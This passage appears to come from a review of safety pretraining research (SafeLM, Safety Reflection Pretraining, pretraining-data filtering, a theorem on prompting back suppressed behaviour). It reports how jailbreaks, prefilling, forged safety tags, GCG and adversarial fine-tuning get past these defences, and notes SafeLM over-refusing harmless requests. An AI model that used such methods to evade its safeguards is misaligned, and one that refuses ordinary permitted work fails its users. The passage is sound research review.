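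The safety-pretrained model had also seen the refusals in RefuseWeb, so the 11% isn't a result without refusal training.

### What each dataset added

The team then fine-tuned all the models to follow instructions. The training data included two collections of safety examples, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so that the standard model would also have a strong defence. Afterwards, every model had an ASR near zero on four benchmarks of harmful requests: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and a set from the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC). Testing only at this stage would have suggested that safety pretraining made no difference.

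The models' ASRs diverged after one more round of fine-tuning, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no harmful content. The table shows the ASR after that round for models with different pretraining data.

| Pretraining data | ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The above, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
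| The above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above, plus the warning token and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Surprisingly, the model trained on only the safest text did worse than the one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. De Guzman similarly believes a model must learn about harm to resist it, but Maini and colleagues' experiment is much better. Still, the difference is only five points, and it would be good to replicate it in a second pair of pretraining runs.

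Moral lessons had the smallest effect of the three datasets in the paper's results, 5.1 points compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten text, although the paper credits them with the largest gain. The order may have affected these figures, because the team added the datasets one after another and the later ones had less room to help. Nobody tested moral lessons alone, so we don't know whether they would work without the refusals they were made from.

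The rewritten text is the addition most relevant to whether a model can do without refusal training, because it explains harmful topics but isn't built around refusing requests. The model with rewritten text did only 5.2 points better than the one trained on raw text. Another 13.6 points came from the refusal dialogues and the moral lessons based on them, so most of the data's benefit seems to come from teaching refusals earlier and in more varied forms.

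Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row reflects a change in how the model generates answers as well as in what it learned, so the drop from 20.0% to about 8% isn't purely a result of pretraining.

Every model in the table had also gone through safety tuning, so the experiment measures how well safety tuning survives harmless fine-tuning after different kinds of pretraining. Losing safety tuning this way is a real problem, and SafeLM appears to help with it. But the table doesn't show how a model would do with safety pretraining and no safety tuning, and the experiment used fine-tuning on maths, not jailbreak prompts. Maini and colleagues report no tests with GCG or any other optimised attack.

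### Adding the token early or late

Maini and colleagues also tested whether the warning token has to be in the pretraining data. The ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 8% when they introduced the token during pretraining, and about 30% when they pretrained a model in the standard way and introduced the token only during instruction tuning. They take this as support for their view that alignment only hides unsafe patterns.

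The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing. If "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in the paper, then the model given the token only in instruction tuning was also not trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. It was trained on far fewer examples of the token too, because instruction tuning uses much less data. A fairer test would give both models the same safety data and about the same number of warning tokens.

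Adding the token late still lowered the 38.8% baseline by almost nine points, to 30%. Using the token in pretraining together with SafeBeam lowered the 20.0% reached with the other datasets by about twelve points, to 8%. The two reductions are much closer in size than the final figures, but they start from different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable either.

### Is SafeLM just a weaker model?

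Maini and colleagues found no overall loss of ability. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. They also tested the models on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, from the PHTest benchmark, and found no increase in over-refusal, although they mention a modest downside in the paper's introduction.

Scores on some of these benchmarks had little room to fall because the raw-data model could barely answer the questions. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the raw-data model scored 27.4% and the safety-pretrained one 28.8%. On GSM8K, they scored 7.0% and 4.7%.

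In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, a different group (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared the instruction-tuned SafeLM with a more capable public model, SmolLM2-1.7B. They gave SmolLM2 the same safety tuning as SafeLM, then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K. Average ASR on the same four benchmarks of harmful requests, again measured with the HarmBench classifier, rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2.

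This supports the main finding, since SafeLM again kept its safety much better. But the rates are very different from the original ones. Maini and colleagues reported about 8% for their best model after the same kind of fine-tuning, which is ten times higher. ASRs from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the models, benchmarks and judge have the same names.

SafeLM also averaged 27.4% on four tests of general ability, against 48.0% for the public SmolLM2. Most of this gap probably comes from differences other than safety pretraining in how the two models were trained. Shang and colleagues interpret the lower score as a possible effect of safety pretraining, but the original raw-data model was about as weak as SafeLM on MMLU and GSM8K without any.

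But if so, the comparison of robustness isn't clean either, since some of SafeLM's low ASR could come from weakness.

The most helpful evidence on this point comes from the same study's attempt to transfer SafeLM's safety to better models. The team used on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's predictions on text the student writes. The student, SmolLM2, continued prompts from SafeLM's safety data. At each position, training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the teacher, the base version of SafeLM. The team mixed in ordinary instruction and safety data to preserve the student's abilities.

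The table compares the student with the two original models and with two variants of the method.

| Model | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with safety tuning | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, taught by SafeLM on SafeLM's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
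| SmolLM2, taught by a safety-tuned model on its own text | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

The student that learned from SafeLM on its own text kept all of its general ability and much of SafeLM's robustness, so low general ability doesn't fully explain SafeLM's results. A teacher with only safety tuning gave no lasting benefit. The method helped larger models less. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K from 16.66% to 11.86%.

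This result counts against the strongest version of the argument for safety pretraining. The student was pretrained on ordinary text and learned from SafeLM only afterwards. If a later training stage can produce part of the same robustness, safety can last without being present from the start, although in this case the teacher still needed safety pretraining.

Shang and colleagues also replaced some of the maths problems in the fine-tuning data with unsafe questions and answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, then tested the models on 500 other unsafe questions from the same dataset. SafeLM's ASR was 23.2% when a fifth of the data was harmful and 40.8% when two fifths were. The safety-tuned SmolLM2 had an ASR of 38.4% with no harmful data and 57.4% when a tenth was harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful data weakens SafeLM's safety more slowly, but can still remove much of it.

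### When to start

SafeLM's pretraining included safety data from the first step. It's unclear whether this is the best time to introduce such data. A model might need to learn ordinary language before it can make sense of moral lessons, or it might learn unsafe habits if the lessons come too late.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They used only safe text at first and introduced the SafeLM data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. In a fourth setting, labelled 100%, they used only safe text throughout.

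The best starting point depended on how the models generated their answers. With ordinary decoding (here, sampling from the ten most likely tokens), starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest base and instruction-tuned models, and starting at 20% was safest after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding, which agrees with the earlier finding that training on only the safest data doesn't produce the safest model.

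Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because the model has longer to connect the warning token with unsafe text. To examine this, they trained linear classifiers to tell safe from unsafe text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers worked best on models that had seen the token from the start, but these weren't the safest models under ordinary decoding. A model can evidently have a clear internal signal of harm that has little influence on its answers, which fits what Guo and colleagues found when harmless fine-tuning damaged refusals.

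In this study, a model that starts seeing safety data 60% of the way through training sees it for only the remaining 40%, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest, so quantity can't explain everything. They are probably right, but a stronger test would keep the amount of safety data fixed and vary when the model sees it. That would be expensive because each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 H100 GPUs.

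Starting early did not obviously reduce general ability. Average accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% and was highest for the 0% model. That model scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. With SafeBeam, however, models that started earlier refused slightly more harmless requests.

### GCG against SafeLM's training data

Sam and colleagues also ran GCG, an optimised jailbreak missing from the original SafeLM paper, on each model for 500 steps, with "Sure" as the target opening.

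With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much more robust than those that started at 0% or saw only safe text. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

The SafeBeam result is odd because SafeBeam worked best with a start at 0% on the ordinary safety tests. If that was because the model had longer to learn the token, the same pattern should appear here. Sam and colleagues call the GCG result surprising but don't explain it.

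It may also overstate the protection, because the attack was optimized only to make "Sure" likely. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could search for a suffix that also keeps the warning token's probability low, so that SafeBeam would no longer discard the harmful candidates. The study doesn't test such an adaptive attack. GCG requires access to the weights, and an attacker who has them could also turn SafeBeam off.

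The study suggests that the benefits of starting time seen on direct requests don't carry over to an optimised jailbreak unless the decoding method changes too. The result with ordinary decoding only compares starting times, so it doesn't show that safety pretraining as a whole has no effect on GCG. Measuring that effect would require running the same attack on a model pretrained on raw web text, which wasn't among the four settings.

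### Other attacks on a filtered model

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests two of the SafeLM project's instruction-tuned models against a wider range of attacks. One was a baseline, and the other was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The description of the filtered model mentions no rewriting, refusals or warning token, so it was probably closer to the "only text with a score of 0" row than to the full SafeLM.

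The team used five kinds of attack:

- Few-shot prompting, which puts examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the real request. It needs only the ability to write a long prompt.
- A universal version of GCG, which looks for one piece of text that works on many requests.
- Latent-space attacks, which alter the model's internal activations directly.
- Full fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful compliance, for 1,218 steps.
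- LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples.

They tested each model on 250 new harmful requests. GPT-4o graded whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work, so an incompetent answer was less likely to count as a full success.

The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the baseline and substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompting. Both models were fairly resistant to universal GCG and latent-space attacks, even after the team tuned them, so these tests show little about the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues warn that these models are small and that larger ones may behave differently.

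Their results add evidence from actual jailbreaks to the case against relying on safe text alone. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts but not from learning a general willingness to comply, which takes no special knowledge. Few-shot prompting fits this account well, since the model can learn how to comply from the examples in the prompt even if it couldn't from its pretraining text.

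The team also tried adding defences to both models after training. Fine-tuning them to give plausible but wrong answers to harmful requests was largely ineffective. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes harmful material, did work. For these two models, it protected against jailbreaks better than filtering the pretraining data had.

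## Inserting safety judgements throughout the pretraining text

SafeLM's warning token appears at random positions in unsafe text, so it can come before the harmful part of a passage. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues instead place a short judgement directly after each passage, and they label safe passages as well as unsafe ones. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), is meant to produce a model that regularly checks its own output and stops when the output becomes harmful.

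### A verdict every 100 words

Li and colleagues prepare each pretraining document as follows:

1. They split it into sentences and join neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words.
2. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe" and adds a category, such as "Violent", to the unsafe ones.
3. They insert the label after the segment, between tags that mark it as a judgement.
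4. After an unsafe label, they also insert an end-of-text token, the signal at which a model stops writing.
5. They put all the segments back together in their original order.

SRP keeps all of the document's text, including what comes after an end-of-text token. The model therefore still trains on the unsafe segment and everything that followed it, but it also learns that the text ends after an "Unsafe" verdict.

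The post-training examples use the same format, with a judgement of the user's request at the start of each answer and another after every segment. The finished model therefore judges its own answer as it writes, and a judgement of "unsafe" ends the answer. This works with ordinary decoding, whereas SafeLM's token needs SafeBeam to have its full effect.

Inserting judgements more often seems to make models more robust. With 360-million-parameter models, prefilling attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time when the segments between judgements had up to 100 words, 27.0% with 200 words and 39.4% with 300. The rate was lower again, at 33.0%, with 1,000-word segments, but models trained with the shortest segments were the most robust to every attack.

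### Working out a forbidden answer from permitted facts

Li and colleagues argue that making the training data safe isn't enough, because a model can learn to give harmful answers from harmless text. This is hard to test on web pages, since nobody can list everything a web corpus implies. They therefore built MedSafetyWorld, the invented medical world from the opening section, with 10,000 drugs and 1,500 health outcomes, some of them unsafe. Random links determine which drug, or pair of drugs, causes which outcome.

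Only statements that go from an unsafe outcome back to a drug count as harmful. "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful because it would help someone who wants to cause heart failure. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless because it warns about a side effect.

The team pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of these statements, then taught them to refuse harmful questions. Every model refused when asked directly. The team then attacked the models by prefilling the start of the answer, and separately by fine-tuning them on 5,000 harmless examples. An attack counted as successful only if the model named a drug that really causes the outcome, so vague or incoherent answers couldn't raise the attack success rate.

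| Treatment of the pretraining data | ASR under prefilling | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of unsafe outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |
| Harmful statements removed, judgements inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

With the harmful statements removed, the model could still work backwards from the side-effect warnings, because statements about safe outcomes had taught it to identify a drug from an outcome.

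The model may have had extra help, though, because the training data also included sentences that mention a drug and its outcome together without saying that one causes the other. Li and colleagues don't appear to have restricted these to safe outcomes, so a model could have linked "heart failure" to "drug B" without having to reverse a warning. The experiment still shows that removing explicit instructions doesn't always stop a model from finding the answer, but the model probably inferred less than the results suggest.

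The poor result for rewriting is less surprising given that the rewritten statements still contained the harmful fact, even though they described the outcome as dangerous. The experiment also tested only one simple kind of rewriting, whereas SafeLM's rewriting was more varied and its training data also included refusals and moral lessons.

Removing all mentions of unsafe outcomes lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Some of these questions were about side effects, which this model could not have learned about in pretraining. If a third of the questions were about side effects, a model that got them all wrong and did as well as before on the rest would score about 49%. The missing facts alone could therefore explain the whole drop. Not knowing about side effects is still a serious flaw, since patients need that information.

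With judgements, accuracy was 75.00%. The model kept its knowledge of side effects and mostly stopped before using it to answer a harmful question.

One of the two prefilled openings was a "Safe" tag, which imitates a favourable judgement. It succeeded against SRP 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the other opening, the word "The". In a harder version of the world, where drugs cause intermediate changes in the body that combine to cause an outcome, the rates were 16.8% and 0.4%. Forging a safety judgement is an obvious adaptive attack on SRP, and these results suggest that it deserves more testing.

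### Jailbreaking a model trained on web text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with and without judgements. Before any post-training, they gave the models the unfinished harmful texts that the SafeLM team had written for testing base models. The ASR was 9.89% for the standard model and 2.92% for the model trained with judgements.

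This is the paper's only test on web-trained models that had received no safety tuning. The result is encouraging, but the prompts did not include a jailbreak. The figures are also not comparable with those from Maini and colleagues, because the standard model's 9.89% was already lower than the 11% they reported for their safety-pretrained base model.

Before the jailbreak tests, the team post-trained the models on a general instruction dataset that included WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, the safety datasets that SafeLM also used. The team added examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues had done. The standard model therefore had fairly strong ordinary safety tuning, and it refused nearly all direct requests.

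For the prefilling attack, the team supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions. They ran GCG on two other sets of harmful requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was instructed to count vague or partial answers and any expression of willingness as successful attacks, so these ASRs should be higher than a stricter judge would give.

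| Model | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgements | 64.24% | 21.19% | 35.70% |
| Judgements in pretraining only | 65.45% | 22.37% | 60.15% |
| Judgements in post-training only | 17.68% | 4.89% | 7.41% |
| Judgements in both (SRP) | 7.47% | 2.89% | 1.56% |
| SafeLM | 60.91% | 24.89% | 23.55% |

SRP did much better than the standard model on all three tests and lost almost no general ability. It averaged 46.77% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, against 47.56% for the standard model, and followed instructions about equally well.

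Many attacks on the other models failed without producing a refusal. Under GCG on DirectHarm4, the standard model gave no recognisable refusal in about 90% of cases, but the judge found harmful compliance in only 21%. Small models often respond to a garbled prompt with something irrelevant or incoherent. Li and colleagues therefore report both measures, and SRP did best on both.

### SafeLM under the same attacks

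SafeLM was almost as easy to jailbreak by prefilling as the standard model, and it did slightly worse under GCG on DirectHarm4. Its resistance to harmless fine-tuning evidently doesn't extend to these attacks. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure of filtering and rewriting, as in MedSafetyWorld.

The comparison can't establish that, because SafeLM differs from the other models in many ways, including training on about six times as many tokens and using different instruction data. The results also include no separate figures for prefilling or GCG with SafeBeam, which might have helped. The standard model is a better comparison for SRP because it trained on the same web pages and the same kind of instruction data.

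SafeLM also refused more harmless requests. It refused to write a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, although Maini and colleagues had found no increase in over-refusal on a different benchmark. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but the ASR rose. At least some of the released model's caution therefore seems to come from its post-training.

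### How much does pretraining contribute?

When Li and colleagues inserted judgements only in pretraining and then used ordinary post-training, the model was no safer than the standard one against prefilling, and it did much worse under GCG on AdvBench. They attribute this to the mismatch between the pretraining and post-training text. When answering users, the model didn't apply whatever it had learned about judging web pages.

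Judgements in post-training alone were far more effective. They cut the ASR under prefilling from 64.24% to 17.68%, and adding judgements to pretraining as well lowered it to 7.47%. On all three tests, the post-training judgements alone achieved more than four fifths of the reduction seen with both. Adding the pretraining judgements still removed more than half of the remaining successes under prefilling and about four fifths of those under GCG on AdvBench.

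Part of this extra benefit comes from SRP recognising harm more reliably. On a test of labelled responses, SRP caught 91.22% of the unsafe ones, compared with 80.35% for the model with judgements only in post-training. But slightly fewer of SRP's "Unsafe" verdicts were correct (94.89% against 97.75%). Under attack, SRP was less likely to judge harmful output safe or to stop making judgements.

Pretraining seems to have mattered more in MedSafetyWorld, where the forged "Safe" tag worked 44.2% of the time on a model with judgements only in post-training, against 7.6% for SRP. The artificial setting may therefore exaggerate the benefit of adding judgements during pretraining, although the models' much smaller size could also explain the difference.

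SRP beat post-training alone at every size the team tried, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But among models trained with judgements only in post-training, the larger ones were better at recognising unsafe text. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need judgements only in the later part of pretraining, which would also be cheaper.

Their ablation can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of using more examples, because SRP was trained on judgements across 100 billion tokens of web text as well as in post-training. Minder and colleagues controlled for this better by training two models on exactly the same short first-person comments about values. They inserted the comments into roughly 10% of the pretraining documents, throughout pretraining for one model and only in the final stage for the other. After identical post-training, the model trained on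 the comments only in the final stage was at least as resistant to jailbreaks as the other.

Their comments express values and don't tell the model to stop, so the result may not apply to SRP. The result still weakens the case for putting judgements throughout the pretraining text if the only goal is to resist jailbreaks. Concentrating the judgements near the end might work just as well, and developers could train an existing model on them without restarting pretraining.

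### Fine-tuning with and without the provider's help

Li and colleagues designed SRP for a company that keeps its model's weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through a paid service. The company can add its own examples to a customer's data and control how the model runs afterwards. In the main fine-tuning tests, the team mixed about 30 examples from each model's original post-training into the fine-tuning data. For SRP, they also changed the chat template, the fixed text around each conversation, so that every answer had to begin with a judgement.

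Under these conditions, SRP's ASR on DirectHarm4 was 0% after fine-tuning on the GSM8K maths problems and 7% after adversarial fine-tuning on harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. The standard model and SafeLM both exceeded 75% after adversarial fine-tuning, and SafeLM still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam. A model trained to make judgements only in post-training also remained robust after fine-tuning on the maths data, but it soon stopped making them under adversarial fine-tuning. Greater resistance to adversarial fine-tuning is the clearest practical advantage of putting judgements into pretraining.

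SafeLM did much worse in the study by Li and colleagues than in the one by Shang and colleagues, where its ASR was 40.8% after fine-tuning on data that was two fifths harmful. Li and colleagues used a harsher attack, fine-tuning for several passes on almost entirely harmful data. They also used a different judge and different test questions.

SRP's protection depended heavily on the company's cooperation. Without the added examples and the changed template, the model's ASR rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on the maths problems and 79.5% after adversarial fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it this way, so SRP offers little protection against a determined attacker once the weights are public. The 20.75% is harder to interpret because the paper gives no result for the standard model without the added examples.

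Adding old safety examples to the fine-tuning data can keep the ASR low even without special pretraining. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry samples, the ASR on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. With 3,000 safety examples mixed in, the ASR was about 2% for every model, including those pretrained on ordinary web text. SRP's 0% after the maths problems may therefore be largely due to the added examples.

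A company with this much control could more simply run the classifier on the model's answers. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B caught 91.3% of unsafe responses on the same benchmarks where SRP caught 91.22%, which makes sense because SRP learned from the classifier's labels. A customer's fine-tuning wouldn't affect a separate classifier. SRP avoids running a second model, but Li and colleagues don't test whether it protects better than a separate classifier does.

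The team also had a 20-billion-parameter model add a hint of about 15 words to each judgement, describing what the next segment would cover. This reduced the ASR under prefilling to 0.30%. It's unclear why, since most of the hints have nothing to do with safety. Even with the hints, fine-tuning on the maths problems without the company's help raised the ASR from 0% to 33.5%. Generating the labels and hints for 100 billion tokens took about 3,200 hours of computing time on Nvidia H200 chips.

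### Safety training at an earlier date

SRP avoids RLHF, at least directly, because it uses only next-token prediction on text that a classifier has labelled.

The case that SRP avoids explicit safety training is much weaker. Its pretraining text contains an explicit safety verdict every 100 words or so, and the end-of-text token trains the model to stop after an unsafe one. Unlike refusal training, this teaches the model to assess any text, not just to decline requests. But the developers still decide what counts as harmful and train the model to act on that decision. Like SafeLM's refusal dialogues, SRP falls outside the definition of safety tuning only because it is applied during pretraining.

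The model that resisted jailbreaks had also gone through ordinary safety tuning. Li and colleagues didn't test a model whose post-training kept the judgements but left out the safety datasets. That test would show whether a learned habit of checking for harm can stop a jailbreak without any training on refusals.

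## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A model can also resist an attack because it never learned what the attacker wants to know. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in the main experiments of *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about biological weapons from the training data, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest, and attacked them without giving them any formal instruction tuning or safety tuning. This is the cleanest test so far of whether a model can be robust without learning to refuse.

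However, this tests whether the models lack dangerous knowledge. They had no trained refusals to bypass, so these attacks aren't jailbreaks as Xu and colleagues define the term. An attack succeeds here if it gets correct answers out of the model.

### Filtering 400 million documents

The models first trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. In a second stage, called annealing, they trained on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, reference works and instructions. About a sixth of the annealing data came from Flan, a large collection of instruction-following examples, so the models had some practice at answering questions.

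The filter worked as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky areas of biology, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. A simple program searched every document for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them.
3. The strong filter dropped all the other documents. A gentler version passed them to a small fine-tuned classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which dropped only those that it scored as dangerous.

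The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter used only the blocklist in pretraining but added the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens, because the filtered datasets repeated some text to replace what was removed. The most compute-intensive version of the filter increased training compute by less than 1%.

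In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The team preferred to remove too much, which was probably wise, because in MedSafetyWorld, deleting only the explicitly harmful statements left enough related facts for a model to work out the answers.

### What the filtered models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless but close to what a weapon maker would need. The original benchmark can be gamed, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a cloze version, which never shows the model the options together and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Guessing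 scores 25% on both new versions.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

On the cloze questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering looked less effective on the multiple-choice questions, where the strongly filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Some of that remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks that still work on the stricter question set. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain why the filtered models scored lower.

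The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge either. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The filter was built from the same collection of papers that supplied some of the benchmark's questions, so it may be better at removing the knowledge this benchmark tests than the knowledge a real attacker needs.

### Two defences added after training

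For comparison, the team gave the unfiltered model two of the best available post-training defences. Neither teaches refusals.

Circuit breaking trains small LoRA adapters at several layers of the network to keep the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text, but make them orthogonal to the original activations on dangerous text, meaning that they point in an unrelated direction. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of the dangerous subject so that it can't produce a useful answer.

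Latent adversarial training adds an adversary to this process, an optimiser that searches at each training step for small changes to the hidden activations that would bring back the unwanted behaviour. The model is trained to resist these changes. Here the adversary changed activations at six layers and took four optimisation steps for each training step.

O'Brien and colleagues then ran the following attacks. The table compares filtering alone with circuit breaking on the unfiltered model, with or without latent adversarial training.

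| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 example questions with answers | A prompt | Filtering helped, but circuit breaking did better |
| Universal GCG | The weights, to find the text | Filtering did better on average |
| Changes to internal activations | The weights | Filtering did better on cloze questions, circuit breaking with adversarial training on multiple choice |
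| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | The weights | Filtering was unaffected; circuit breaking soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on risky biology papers | The weights and the papers | Filtering did much better |
| A passage containing the answer | A prompt | Filtering failed; circuit breaking resisted |
| Fine-tuning plus such a passage | The weights, the papers and the passage | Every defence failed |

Filtering made the largest difference against fine-tuning attacks. The team trained each model on 305 million tokens of risky biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training defences. The attack was demanding because the papers included sources for the benchmark's questions.

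Fine-tuning on harmless text is arguably the more revealing comparison between circuit breaking and data filtering. Circuit breaking disrupts access to knowledge that remains in the network, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo the disruption. The filtered models had no hidden knowledge for the fine-tuning to restore.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much protection. One attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data could be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP benchmark cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the questions, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker might spend a lot less.

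### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to test whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. The models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so connecting one to a search engine could restore some of the knowledge that the filter removed. The researchers note that an attacker could also read the search results without the model, which limits the extra danger, although a capable model might still explain or combine the results.

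Circuit breaking made the models bad at using the abstracts, and it worked well with filtering. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also improved its resistance to few-shot prompts and to changes in its activations. However, fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every model, including those with both defences.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, because wrong beliefs might be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models guess.

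### A theorem about suppressed behaviour

There is a theoretical reason to expect removing dangerous knowledge to work better than suppressing it. Safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can always bring back a behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated.

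They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone prompts the model. A function B scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt whatsoever, the bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number.
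- The components are distinguishable. If the bad component writes a text, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average in the logarithm of the ratio.

Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The length of the prompt, in sentences, is

n = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The prompt in the proof consists of sentences written by the bad component. Each sentence is evidence that the bad component is the author, and the model updates on it much as Bayes' rule requires. The log-odds in favour of the bad component start near −ln(1/α) and rise by at least β per sentence on average, so enough sentences will make the bad component the more likely author, however low the odds were at the start.

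For example, suppose that ln(1/α) is 24, which gives the bad component a weight of about one in 26 billion. Let β be 10 and ε be 0.1. Then

n = (24 + 2.30 + 1.39) / 10 ≈ 2.8

so three sentences are enough. If further safety training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, ln(1/α) rises by 6.9 and n rises to about 3.5, so the attacker needs a fourth sentence. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln(100)/10, or about half a sentence. These inputs are realistic by the paper's own estimates. For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20.

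The effort an attack requires grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing α achieves little unless it reaches zero. The theorem no longer applies at zero, which is the formal argument for removing a capability.

Filtering doesn't make α exactly zero, because a language model gives every string of text some probability. But a component that reliably states correct facts the model never learned would have an extremely small weight. The attacker would also have trouble writing the prompt. Anyone can write a few disagreeable sentences, but a prompt drawn from a component that can correctly explain how to make a weapon would already contain some of the dangerous information. That resembles the prompt attack that filtering couldn't stop, in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstracts.

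The theorem is also limited to models with fixed weights and no separate classifier checking their answers. Nobody can extract the true components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a version of Llama 2 13B Chat they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The ordinary chat model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences from this substitute, close to the length their fitted values predicted.

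The theorem applies equally to base models and models trained with RLHF. However, Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times smaller in the base model than in the RLHF version. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer (a smaller α) but also easier to single out with a prompt (a larger β). If so, the larger β would offset some of the benefit of the smaller α.

### The case for keeping some harmful text

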